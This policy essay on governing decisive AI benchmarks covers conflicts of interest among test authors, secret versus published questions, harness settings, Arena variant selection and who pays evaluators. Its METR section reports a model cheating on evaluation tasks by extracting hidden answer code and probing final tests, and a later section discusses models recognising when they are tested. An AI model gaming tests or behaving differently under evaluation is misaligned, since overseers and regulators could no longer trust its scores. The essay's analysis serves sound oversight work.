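People who write tests outside the big companies can also have conflicts of interest. One of Guha's co-authors, Christopher Manning, advises several companies that work with language models and is a partner in an investment firm, AIX Ventures. The article discloses both roles. François Chollet and Mike Knoop, who founded the ARC Prize to run the ARC-AGI benchmarks, also founded an AI lab, Ndea, which they announced in January 2025. Abdu and Jacobs note that the ARC Prize Foundation wants its evaluations to guide regulators as well as researchers. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI created another prominent benchmark, *Humanity's Last Exam*. Meta bought 49% of Scale AI in June 2025.

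These ties show that a ban on developers' employees would be too narrow, because it would miss a founder of a smaller lab, a professor with a paid advisory role and a company that a developer partly owns. All of the ties are public, and none of them shows that a test is biased.

### Separating specifications, infrastructure and evaluation

One way to keep developers out of the important decisions is to give those decisions to a separate institution with separate funding. Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy proposed this in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, written at the Council on Foreign Relations in July 2026 in response to Hassabis's plan. Nguyen was chief AI officer at the National Security Agency and Tabassi was chief AI adviser at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), so both know the government side of testing well.

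Nguyen and colleagues divide the work into specifications, infrastructure and evaluation. Specifications define what "safe" and "tested" mean, and should be written without any money from AI companies. Infrastructure is the shared equipment for running tests. Developers could pay for it and lend their engineers, perhaps through MLCommons, an engineering body that already runs benchmarks. Institutions with a record of serving the public would carry out the evaluations. Nguyen and colleagues suggest combining RAND, a research institute with experience of classified work, with groups that know about civil rights, such as the Center for Democracy and Technology. Intelligence officials could share information about threats to help improve the tests, but would not write them.

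Unlike the independence of a board, this separation does not depend on who the board members are. Nguyen and colleagues report a concern that the interests of FINRA's public governors can change and pull the board away from public priorities. A developer with no role in writing specifications has less to gain from a friendly governor.

They do not explain where the neutral money for their plan would come from. They want no dollar "generated by an AI company" to influence the standards, which, taken literally, would rule out even a compulsory levy on developers. Government funding can be cut, and Guha and colleagues name recent cuts as a reason NIST may no longer be able to do this sort of work. A levy seems acceptable if the law sets the amount, the treasury collects it and no company can withhold its share.

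Specifications and infrastructure are also hard to separate. Google once used an unusual prompting method that put its Gemini model ahead of OpenAI's GPT-4 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Guha and colleagues report that GPT-4 did better when researchers tested both models the same way. An engineer on loan from a developer could similarly influence results by choosing the tools or the number of attempts a model gets. Any setting that can change a score should therefore count as part of the specification, even if developers pay for the computers.

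### A rule on who may write a decisive benchmark

Separate institutions still need a rule about whom they may employ. Nguyen and colleagues ask for conflict rules that make evaluation a career instead of a stepping stone to a job at a developer, but they do not spell them out. A workable version could read as follows:

1. The rule covers founders, directors, employees and paid advisers of any company whose models the benchmark scores, or which is building a model that would compete with them. It also covers shareholders, including former staff who kept their options, and anyone who has provided such a company with substantial funding. Shares held through a diversified fund do not count.
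2. These people may not choose what the benchmark measures, select the final items, set the scoring rule or test settings, fix the weights or thresholds, approve corrections, or retire the benchmark.
3. The bar lasts until two years after the person's last job, payment or shareholding. Authors may not take a job, fees or shares from a covered company until a year after they stop working on the benchmark.
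4. A covered company may not fund the benchmark, except through a levy set by law, or own any of its items. An organisation it pays to write tests counts as a paid adviser.
5. Developers may submit items, report faults, explain how to get the best performance out of their models and comment on drafts. The authors publish these submissions, apart from the text of held-out items, and reply to them in writing.
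6. No developer may supply more than a tenth of the items, and a developer's own items do not count towards its own score.

The time limits are a judgment call. US government ethics rules generally keep officials away from matters involving a former employer for one year, and several presidents have asked their appointees to accept two years. A lifelong ban would exclude many people who understand frontier models and have chosen to leave the industry. Shareholdings should be treated more strictly than past jobs, because a former employee with options has a financial stake in every new score, however long ago they left.

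The last clause stops a developer from using the items it submits to lower its own model's score. Suppose a developer wants to stay below a threshold of 58% and supplies ten of a benchmark's 100 items, all tasks that its model cannot do. The model solves none of these and 54 of the other 90, so it scores 54% and the scheme does not apply. Without the developer's own items, it scores 60% and the scheme applies. The developer might also submit tasks that a rival's model happens to do well, so the rule limits how many it can supply and leaves the final selection to others.

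The rule would have changed the cases above if those tests had been decisive. OpenAI could have contributed problems to FrontierMath but could not have commissioned or owned the set, and Epoch would have had to choose between taking OpenAI's commission and writing the official test. OpenAI could have published both of its SWE-bench audits, but someone else would have decided how to act on them. Manning could submit questions but could not set the threshold for a company he advises. Paul Christiano would have to stay out of CAISI's benchmark decisions until two years after leaving the OpenAI foundation's board.

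METR is a harder case because it accepts free computing from developers. This is strictly a form of payment, but a rule that treated it as one would exclude some of the most experienced test writers. It seems better to allow free computing when the evaluator uses it only to test the donor's models and discloses the amount. The rule also doesn't cover friendships, or an author who hopes for a job with a developer in a few years.

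### The objection that only developers have the expertise

The obvious objection to this rule is that it would exclude the people who know most. Nguyen and colleagues want to keep the industry out of specifications, but they accept that expertise has increasingly moved to private companies. They add that no institution, public or private, has yet evaluated frontier models at scale. Mistakenly clearing a dangerous model would be worse than using a slightly biased test.

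Different decisions require different expertise. Developers know most about getting a model to perform at its best, and the rule lets them explain how to do this to the people writing the test. Writing good items depends much more on knowing the subject. Mathematicians wrote the FrontierMath problems, and OpenAI hired software engineers to check SWE-bench. A regulator could hire virologists and security researchers in the same way. Setting a threshold involves deciding how much danger the public should accept, and an AI engineer has no special qualification for that.

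Dividing the work also has precedents. NIST has tested facial recognition software since 1994, as the technology moved from prototypes to commercial products. Vendors submit their software, and NIST runs it on private data that they cannot see. MLPerf, which academics and large companies started in 2018 to compare the speed of AI hardware, shows that competitors can agree on common measurements. Guha and colleagues use it as a model for a consortium in which public bodies choose the tasks, academics design the procedures, customers provide money and legal knowledge, and developers give technical support. They consider this second-best because the customers funding it would probably steer the tasks towards their own needs.

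These precedents are encouraging but involve easier problems. There are definite answers to whether two photographs show the same person and which chip is faster, but there is no agreed way to measure whether a model would deceive its operators. Frontier tests also quickly become too easy. According to OpenAI, the best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An independent institution would need permanent staff to keep replacing its tests, and it would have to compete with developers to hire them.

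The objection is strongest for automated research, because only the developer has the records. The rule can still work if outsiders define the measure and rate a random sample of projects, while the company supplies the files and explains them. Where outsiders cannot yet do this, a regulator could treat a figure such as Anthropic's 26% as a reason to investigate, with no automatic consequence. Nguyen and colleagues recommend certifying a company's processes and continuous monitoring instead of one model's score on one date. They also recommend stating openly that the first evaluations deserve only provisional confidence.

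### What existing laws and standards require

No widely used law or standard appears to contain a full rule of this kind. ISO tries to balance interests, so it lets manufacturers take part along with everyone else. Scientific journals generally settle for disclosure, as in Manning's case, and Epoch did the same after the FrontierMath complaint. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, makes large developers publish the thresholds they use to identify catastrophic risks and how they assess them, but lets developers choose the thresholds.

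The EU's AI Act of 2024 comes closer by setting up a scientific panel that helps develop benchmarks and other methods for evaluating general-purpose models. Panel members must be independent of any AI provider and publish a declaration of interests. But the panel mainly advises. The Act also requires providers of the most powerful models to run their own evaluations using standardised protocols, and it does not bar them from helping to write those protocols.

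US criminal law generally bars federal officials from working on matters in which they have a financial interest, unless they get a waiver. This would probably stop a CAISI employee with OpenAI shares from setting a threshold for OpenAI's models. It would not apply to the staff of a private body like the planned Standards Authority. The Authority could put an authorship rule in its bylaws, but unless a law or an outside supervisor protected the rule, the founders might be able to repeal it when a result went against them.

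## Making a test result open to checking and dispute

A decisive benchmark can be inaccurate even if developers are kept from writing it, because independent authors also write faulty questions and an honest tester can choose settings that distort the score. Other people therefore need a way to check the result. They can't judge the questions without seeing them, but publishing the questions lets developers train on them, either deliberately or by collecting them along with the rest of the web.

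Training a model on a test's questions can greatly inflate its score. In *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, Truong, Wang and colleagues cite a small check of OpenAI's GPT-4 on problems from Codeforces, a site for programming contests. The model solved ten out of ten older problems and none of ten recent ones, which suggests it had memorised the older solutions.

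### Secret questions and an open procedure

Truong and colleagues would keep a benchmark's content private and publish its design. The content is the questions, the answers and the scoring rules. The design is a statement of what the benchmark is supposed to measure, with evidence that it does.

Truong and colleagues' main precedent is the SAT, the American university entrance exam. The College Board, which runs it, keeps the current questions confidential but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well the scores predict university grades. Most existing AI benchmarks do only one of these two things. Stanford's HELM publishes nearly everything, so developers can train on it. Scale AI's SEAL leaderboards use hidden questions, but Scale also sells training data to developers, and Truong and colleagues worry that these clients may be training their models on similar tasks.

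AI tests also leak more easily than exams, because a tester who reaches a model over the internet has to send every question to a company's servers, while a student remembers a few questions at most. ARC Prize requires companies to agree not to retain the questions from its ARC-AGI benchmarks, and it releases a new version about once a year. It still calls the set it uses for frontier models "Semi-Private" because some questions may leak. Cheng et al. (2025), in *Position*, propose running tests in a sealed environment, replacing questions continually and publishing material only after a delay. The delay seems especially useful, since outsiders could check retired questions without exposing those still in use.

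How to handle the scoring rule is less clear. Truong and colleagues would keep the rule and its thresholds private, yet they also list scoring methods among the things to publish. A reasonable argument for secrecy comes from economic research they cite, in which an evaluator announces two possible sets of weights and picks one at random, so that the people being evaluated have to spread their effort instead of concentrating on whatever counts most. But weights and thresholds can decide which company a law covers, and people can't challenge a rule they haven't seen. A workable compromise is to fix the rule before testing, leave a sealed copy with an outside party and publish it with the results.

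### A model of how a benchmark loses its value

Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, put the conflict into an equation:

Bₜ₊₁ = [1 − δ(cₜ, zₜ)] · Bₜ + A(Hₜ, Iₜ, aₜ)

- Bₜ is the benchmark's validity in period t, meaning how well its scores distinguish better models from worse ones. Bₜ₊₁ is its validity in the next period.
- δ is the share of that validity lost between the two periods.
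- cₜ is the capability of the best models.
- zₜ is exposure, or how far developers have been able to train on the questions or tune their models to them.
- A is the validity that new work adds.
- Hₜ is access to the few experts who can write hard enough questions.
- Iₜ is investment in replacing and checking questions.
- aₜ is the accountability of the institution that runs the benchmark.

The first half of the equation describes decay. As models improve, they all answer the easier questions correctly, so those questions no longer distinguish between them. Exposure speeds up the decay. The second half describes renewal, which needs experts, money and an institution accountable for its work.

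Esposito and Zhang then distinguish openness about questions (τ_I) from openness about procedure (τ_G). Procedure here includes who governs the benchmark, how they choose question writers, how they check for leaks and when they retire a question. Each kind of openness enters a different half of the equation:

∂Bₜ₊₁/∂τ_I = −(∂δ/∂z)(∂z/∂τ_I) · Bₜ < 0

∂Bₜ₊₁/∂τ_G = (∂A/∂a)(∂a/∂τ_G) > 0

In words, publishing questions increases exposure, which speeds up decay. Publishing the procedure increases accountability, which improves renewal. Some invented numbers show the effect on a benchmark that starts with a validity of 100:

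| Questions | Procedure | Share lost (δ) | Renewal (A) | Validity next period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret | Closed | 0.2 | 10 | 90 |
| Published | Closed | 0.5 | 10 | 60 |
| Published | Open | 0.5 | 20 | 70 |
| Secret | Open | 0.2 | 20 | 100 |

Esposito and Zhang assume the direction of each effect and do not estimate its size, so the equation expresses their argument clearly but is not evidence for it. Two of the assumptions are doubtful. The first is that an open procedure gives developers nothing to exploit, but Truong and colleagues point out that developers can optimise for Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard, because its scoring formula is public. The second is that publishing questions does not improve validity, but publication lets outsiders find mistakes.

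Some evidence supports the assumption that renewing a benchmark is expensive. Esposito and Zhang studied pay on micro1, a platform that supplies professionals for AI training and evaluation. Workers on the hardest quarter of tasks earned a premium about 28 percentage points higher than those on the easiest quarter. The study covers a broader range of work than writing benchmark questions, but it suggests that replacing a leaked set of hard questions would cost a lot.

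### Errors that later audits found

The questions in SWE-bench Verified, the set of 500 programming tasks from the previous section, are public. When OpenAI audited 138 of them in February 2026, it found that at least 59.4% had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. That is about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. If no model could pass any of them, the highest possible score would be about 84%, and a law triggered by a score of 85% would never take effect. In practice models could score higher, because a faulty test may accept some correct solutions, and a model that has memorised the expected answer can pass.

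FrontierMath's errors were more widespread. Epoch AI's correction of June 2026 dealt with errors in 42% of the problems, and the hardest tier shrank from 50 problems to 43. Most of the problems are secret, so mathematicians outside the project could not have found the errors in them.

This is evidence against neglecting to look for errors, but it doesn't show that a decisive benchmark should publish its questions. A few outside experts could inspect a random sample in confidence. If 42% of the problems contain errors, a sample of ten will include at least one faulty problem more than 99% of the time. The experts would still have to recognise the fault, which could take days for research-level mathematics, but checking ten problems is manageable.

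OpenAI and Epoch deserve credit for publishing embarrassing results, but when a testing scheme has legal consequences, checks on its results should not depend on whether a tested developer or the benchmark's owner chooses to make them.

### How the harness changes a score

A test result depends on how the tester runs the model, even if the questions are flawless. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple two-dimensional games with no instructions, in which a model has to work out the rules by playing. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the official leaderboard. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published on 29 July, attributed the low score to the harness, the software used to run the model on the test.

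The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time from its past moves and some brief notes. Once the record grew past 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI kept the reasoning and used "compaction", which summarises a long history, instead of dropping the oldest part. The score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI argued that the higher score better reflects what customers get because its own products use both settings.

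About five weeks later, ARC Prize tested OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, both ways. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that used OpenAI's memory features. With the second harness, it still scored 96.7% when its reasoning effort was set to "none", so in this case the harness affected the score far more than the amount of reasoning did.

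A law that applied to models scoring 80% or more would cover Astra under one harness and exempt it under the other. Both scores are correct. The standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal tools, so it is better for comparing models. But a safety test measures what somebody could do with the model, and a determined attacker would use the best software available, so the higher score is usually more relevant to danger. The tester should therefore try several harnesses, including ones the developer did not build. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3 but cleared every level with a harness Nvidia wrote.

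Readers easily lose track of these differences. The comparison that spread after Astra's launch was 99.9% against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but those scores came from different harnesses. The Next Web also printed it, then corrected the fair comparison to 62.7% against 7.8%. Less visible settings also vary. On SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI reported scores on 477 of the 500 tasks, while Anthropic used all 500. Anthropic also averaged five trials for Claude Opus 4.5 but 25 for Opus 4.6.

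ARC Prize has promised to report both harnesses in future, with clear labels. This seems a good outcome, because a developer made a specific complaint about a harness and readers can now see how much the harness matters. It helped that OpenAI could rerun the public games itself. A small research group with the same complaint would have had more trouble getting attention.

### How the treatment of cheating changes a score

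METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same kind of harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In others, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal what the final tests would check.

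METR calculated the result in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

Counting cheating as failure can understate the model's ability, because it might have solved the task honestly if cheating had been impossible. Counting it as success gives credit for skills the model never showed. Leaving the cheating attempts out removed all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks, which is why that interval is so wide.

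METR did not consider any of these figures robust. It relied partly on other benchmark scores and on the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. That is a sensible way to form a judgment, but under a law that applied at, say, 40 hours, the developer would argue for 11.3 and a critic for 71, and both could cite METR. A scheme has to choose the treatment before anyone knows the score. It should also allow the verdict "inconclusive", with a fixed next step such as testing again on repaired tasks, so that nobody has to treat one of the three numbers as correct.

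### Private testing of many variants

A developer can also raise its score by taking the test many times and publishing only the best result. Chatbot Arena shows users two anonymous answers to their question and lets them vote for the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley-Terry model turns the votes into scores, giving more credit for beating a strong opponent.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined records of about 2 million of these contests and 243 models. It found that the Arena had let some developers test several versions privately and withhold the scores of those they did not release. Meta had 27 private variants on the main leaderboard shortly before it released Llama 4. Google had ten, and no academic lab had any.

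Most of the team worked at Cohere, a developer whose own models compete on the Arena, so they had a stake in the subject, which they disclosed. They also ran an experiment that does not depend on anyone's motives. They submitted two identical copies of one Cohere model under different names. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. The gap was within the published margin of error, so luck alone could move a model several places.

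The gain from choosing the best score is easy to calculate. Suppose a company tests n variants that are all equally good, and each measured score is the true score plus random noise with a standard deviation of 10 points. The noise follows a bell curve and is independent for each variant. On average, a single score is correct. The expected value of the highest score is

E[highest] = true score + 10 × mₙ

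where mₙ is the average maximum of n random draws from a standard bell curve.

| Variants tested | mₙ | Expected overstatement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.56 | 5.6 points |
| 3 | 0.85 | 8.5 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15.4 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20 points |

Any one variant has only a 2.3% chance of scoring at least 20 points too high. With 27 variants, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.977²⁷, or about 46%. The company can expect to publish a score about 20 points too high without having improved anything. Real variants also differ in quality, which increases the spread of scores and the benefit of choosing the best one. Singh and colleagues also simulated this, but the experiment with identical copies is more convincing because their simulated gains are inconsistent: about 100 points from ten variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another.

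The Arena's operators, LMArena, disputed the study in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, saying that it contained several incorrect claims and that all developers may test multiple variants. The Decoder reported that they particularly rejected the claim that submitting more variants automatically brings an advantage. They also said that they publish a score only for the model a company releases. The programmer Simon Willison thought this missed the point, since a company can look at all the private scores before deciding which model to release.

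Their best argument is that users keep voting after the release, so the bias from a lucky start "vanishes rapidly". The bias would disappear if the Arena counted only votes cast after the company made its choice. If it pools old and new votes, the bias only shrinks. For example, a score that is 20 points too high after 2,000 votes would still be about 10 points too high after another 2,000. New votes also can't remove the advantage of learning which variant Arena users like, and their preference may have little to do with the variant's quality elsewhere.

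LMArena did agree that if a company had tested more than ten models in parallel, it would label the company's score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes came in. A company that tests exactly ten avoids the label and can still expect a gain of about 15 points under the assumptions above. Singh and colleagues wanted the Arena to publish every score permanently and to limit private testing, perhaps to three variants at a time. For a decisive benchmark, publishing every score matters more than the limit, because readers can correct for repeated attempts once they know how many there were.

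Singh and colleagues also objected to unequal access to data. They estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of all the Arena's data, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received less than a third. In a training experiment, raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% increased a model's win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9%. A developer that can take a test frequently may therefore learn to do well on it, even if the questions change every day.

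### Measurement inside the industry it measures

Urs Gasser, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Fabienne Marco think problems like these are unavoidable. In *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, published in *Issues in Science and Technology*, they argue that AI tests belong to the industry they measure and are subject to the same competitive pressures. Developers organise their work around the tests, so the tests gradually stop measuring what they originally measured. The economist Charles Goodhart described this effect in monetary policy in 1975.

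Their other concern is that a model can recognise a test. They compare this with Volkswagen, whose engineers wrote software that detected an emissions test and changed how the car ran until the test was over. An AI model might do something similar without anyone telling it to. METR's observation that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about the evaluation environment gives this some support. Gasser and colleagues go too far when they write that models learn from an evaluation while it is happening and adapt immediately. A model can adjust to what it sees during a session, but a lasting change normally requires its developer to train it again. People still make choices in this process, so rules about those choices can help.

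If a model recognises a test, running the same test again will reproduce the misleading score. Gasser and colleagues therefore want institutions that check the tests themselves. These institutions would look for warning signs, such as a sudden jump to near-perfect scores, leading models getting nearly the same score, or test scores rising while results in real use do not. They would use several separate measures instead of one combined score, and evaluators with different incentives. Every major benchmark would expire unless someone showed that it still worked.

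The proposal is a persuasive way to stop people relying on worn-out tests, but an automatic expiry date is risky for a decisive benchmark. If the benchmark lapses before a replacement is ready, the legal duty attached to it could lapse too, which would give developers a reason to delay the replacement. Keeping existing duties in force until a new test takes over would be safer. Gasser and colleagues say little about who could demand a check, although they admit that existing institutions cannot yet carry out these checks.

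### A procedure for disputing results

ARC Prize already has several parts of a good procedure. It publishes its testing code, its model settings and replays of ARC-AGI-3 runs. Staff and board members with a personal interest in a lab must stay out of decisions about that lab. If someone manipulates a result, ARC Prize may remove it and say so publicly. An independent academic panel reviews the testing policy, but not every result. ARC Prize invites people to reproduce its work but gives nobody a right to a rerun, and it bases each score on a single run.

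Publishing this much already lets outsiders find discrepancies. ARC Prize's policy limits any run on the Semi-Private questions to $10,000, yet every Astra run in its results table cost more than $17,000. The explanation may be innocent, such as an outdated limit. A formal procedure would let someone ask about the discrepancy and require ARC Prize to answer.

A procedure for a decisive benchmark could work as follows:

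1. Before testing, the tester publishes the harness, the settings, the number of runs, the treatment of cheating and the conditions for an "inconclusive" verdict. Anything that has to stay secret for now, such as the exact weights, goes to the disputes panel in a sealed copy.
2. Afterwards, the tester publishes the score with its margin of error, the result of every run and variant, including withdrawn ones, and any departure from the plan. Retired questions become public after a fixed delay.
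3. The tested developer, its competitors, public agencies, independent researchers and civil society groups may all request a rerun. They must name a specific fault and explain how it could change the verdict.
4. Someone who suspects bad questions but cannot see them may instead ask for a confidential check of a random sample. The panel grants at least one such check for each version of the benchmark.
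5. Three panel members decide within ten working days and publish their reasons. They have no part in writing or running the test and meet the same conflict-of-interest rule as its authors. They can see the secret questions and logs.
6. If the panel orders a rerun, a different tester carries it out with settings fixed in advance. If the panel has confirmed a fault, the new result replaces the old one. If it has not, the tester averages the two.
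7. The tester records every correction in a permanent public log and recalculates the scores of all the models it affects.

The averaging rule prevents a developer from using disputes to get extra attempts. With noise of 10 points, a company that could keep the better of two scores would gain 5.6 points on average. Planning several runs from the start would also avoid many disputes, because the average of five independent runs has noise of about 4.5 points. The main obstacle is cost, since five runs of Astra at its best setting on the standard harness would cost about $130,000, which is a lot for a nonprofit but little for a frontier developer.

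Letting outsiders file requests will attract some weak complaints. Because each request must name a fault that could change the verdict, the panel should be able to reject most of these quickly. A fee would discourage them too, but it would discourage researchers more than companies, so only developers should pay one. Ten working days is long enough to inspect logs or a few programming tasks but probably too short for research mathematics, so the panel should be able to extend the deadline once. The panel would rule only on whether the result is sound. An appeal against a legal consequence, such as a delayed release, needs a body with legal authority.

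The log should keep the old score visible next to the new one, with the date, the reason and the name of whoever reported the fault. LMArena has kept a public changelog of its scoring methods since September 2025, but individual scores need one too. The Next Web reports that Fortune compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch page for Astra and found that five figures had changed after publication. Astra's hallucination rate, which measures how often it makes things up, went from 4.2% to 2% and back again. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI told Fortune that scores often change in the last hours before a launch, and suggested requiring companies to say what changed whenever they revise a published figure.

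## Choosing who evaluates and who pays them

A disputes panel will have fewer bad results to correct if evaluators have no reason to please developers. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote California's new law on registering AI auditors, says evaluators have told her they "have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in". Evaluators have fears like this whenever a developer can choose, pay or drop them.

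### What honesty costs an evaluator

Suppose an evaluator finds that a client's model is dangerous. If it fails the model, there is a 50% chance the client will switch to another evaluator, which would cost it $10 million in future fees. If it passes the model anyway, it has a 10% chance of being caught and paying a $20 million penalty.

Cost of an honest fail = 0.5 × $10m = $5m

Cost of a false pass = 0.1 × $20m = $2m

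On average, a false pass costs the evaluator $3 million less than an honest fail. If a public fund instead assigns evaluators to developers regardless of whether the evaluators' past verdicts were favourable, an honest fail costs the evaluator nothing. A false pass still costs $2 million, so honesty becomes cheaper without any increase in the penalty.

In general, honesty is cheaper when

q × F > p × L

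where q is the chance of getting caught, F is the penalty, p is the chance that a fail loses the client and L is the value of the lost fees. Changing the arrangement changes one or more of these numbers:

| Arrangement | Honest fail | False pass | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer chooses the evaluator | $5m | $2m | False pass |
| Developer chooses, but retests raise the chance of getting caught to 30% | $5m | $6m | Honest fail |
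| Fund assigns the evaluator | $0 | $2m | Honest fail |
| Fund assigns, but a developer's complaint has a 25% chance of getting the evaluator dropped | $2.5m | $2m | False pass |
| Developer chooses an insurer, which risks a $200m payout instead of the penalty | $5m | $20m | Honest fail |

The fourth row shows how assigning evaluators can fail if developers can still get rid of them. With these numbers, assignment stops working once a developer has more than a 20% chance of removing an evaluator it dislikes.

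Assigning evaluators also doesn't make them work hard. Suppose a careful test costs $1 million more than a superficial one that passes every model, and one model in five is dangerous. The superficial test saves $1 million, and its expected penalty is 0.2 × $2 million, or $400,000. If retests raised the chance of getting caught to 30%, the expected penalty would be $1.2 million, more than the superficial test saves. A good scheme therefore needs someone to check the evaluators' work as well as someone to assign them.

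These calculations leave out conscience and reputation, which also matter. METR depends on developers for access, yet it found that Anthropic's Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research. But a scheme that needs every evaluator to be this willing to annoy a developer would be unwise.

### Evidence from pollution audits and bond ratings

The best evidence on paying auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where polluting factories had to hire private auditors to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan ran a two-year experiment there (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). They randomly chose about half of 473 factories for a new system in which the researchers assigned auditors at random, a central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, and technical staff returned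 to some of the factories to repeat the measurements. In the second year, these auditors also earned more for accurate reports.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulate matter, while the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory had met a limit. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and were more truthful under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from finding more honest people. Factories under the new system also reduced their pollution by an average of about 0.21 standard deviations.

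The Gujarat experiment's lesson about who chooses and pays auditors should carry over to AI fairly well. The pressure on AI evaluators may be stronger, because an auditor in Gujarat had hundreds of possible clients and an evaluator of frontier models has only a handful. The repeat checks are harder to copy, because a technician can measure a chimney's emissions again and compare them with a legal limit, but there is no agreed limit on how deceptive a model may be. The experiment also changed several things at once, so we can't tell from it how well random assignment would have worked by itself.

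Bond ratings provide evidence from a market with only a few raters. A rating agency judges how likely a borrower is to repay, and for decades investors paid for these judgments. Moody's started charging the borrowers in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares the two agencies' ratings of the same corporate bonds. While only Moody's charged borrowers, its ratings were higher on average than S&P's. After S&P switched, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. The increase was concentrated in bonds that promised larger fees or came from weaker borrowers, as one would expect if the fees caused it. This was not a randomised experiment, so other changes in the 1970s may have contributed.

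The same payment system contributed to the 2008 financial crisis. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes how a bank that could not get a top rating from one agency would take its mortgage securities to another. In 2010 the US Senate voted to have a board assign agencies to complex securities, but the final law replaced this with a study, and regulators did not introduce such a system afterwards.

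AI developers could shop for a lenient evaluator as easily as borrowers can shop for a lenient credit rating agency, and this would probably be harder to detect. Investors can eventually compare ratings with the number of borrowers who defaulted. AI disasters are too rare for anyone to check evaluators' accuracy this way, so errors may go unnoticed for years.

### A federal agency that can block a release

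In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei argued that publishing safety information was no longer enough. He had preferred transparency in 2023 and 2024 because nobody yet knew what form the risks would take, and early rules might have missed them. Anthropic's Mythos model convinced him that the risks had arrived. He compared frontier models to cars, aeroplanes and drugs, which are essential but can kill many people if badly designed.

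Amodei's model is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). A qualified third party would test every model above a certain amount of computing power for dangers in cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research. The government could then block or reverse a release, but only over those four risks and with safeguards against political favouritism. Amodei's essay leaves open whether the testers would be government employees or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects, although Axios' *Behind the Curtain* summarises the proposal as a federal agency with blocking power from the first day.

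An agency has no clients to lose, so it loses no fees by failing a model. It can also act on what it finds. But its staff answer to politicians, who can replace its head, as they did at CAISI, or cut its budget. Amodei does not say in his list of proposals who would pay. The agency could charge developers, as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has charged drug companies since 1992. Even those fees give the companies some influence, because Congress has to renew them every five years and the FDA negotiates its review targets with the industry before each renewal.

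The FAA is also an imperfect model. It lets manufacturers' employees do much of the work of certifying aircraft, partly because it lacks the staff. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX killed 346 people, congressional investigators criticised this arrangement and found that Boeing had pressured some of these employees. An AI agency that could not match developers' salaries might delegate in the same way.

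Opponents fear the rules would protect the largest companies. *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, compares Amodei's plan to letting makers of brand-name drugs design an approval process so costly that it keeps generic drugs off the market. A threshold based on computing power would spare most small companies, but not a well-funded newcomer or an open-source developer that crossed it.

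Anthropic later proposed a much narrower power. Kalkar and colleagues report that the draft bill it circulated in October would let the government act only if an evaluation found an "imminent catastrophic risk", meaning one that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. Evaluators can rarely show before release that a disaster is imminent, although they can often show that a model has a dangerous skill.

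### Licensed verifiers competing for business

Many of the bills now under discussion rely on independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that a government licenses to check developers. AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* traces the idea to Gillian Hadfield, who calls it "regulatory markets". The government sets a level of safety, and verifiers compete to certify that developers meet it. Dean Ball has argued for a similar system of "private governance", which he compares to bank supervision. The nonprofit Fathom turned his version into model legislation.

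Supporters of private verification argue that legislators understand frontier models less well than the companies do and that fixed rules would soon become outdated. A private verifier can hire specialists quickly and update its methods without waiting for a new law. Competition should reward the verifiers with the best methods.

That last step depends on what the customers want. A hospital buying an AI system would probably prefer a strict verifier. A developer about to launch a model has more reason to prefer a fast and lenient one. Under most of these proposals, the developer chooses and pays the verifier and can decline to rehire it. The government can revoke a bad verifier's licence, but only after it notices the problem.

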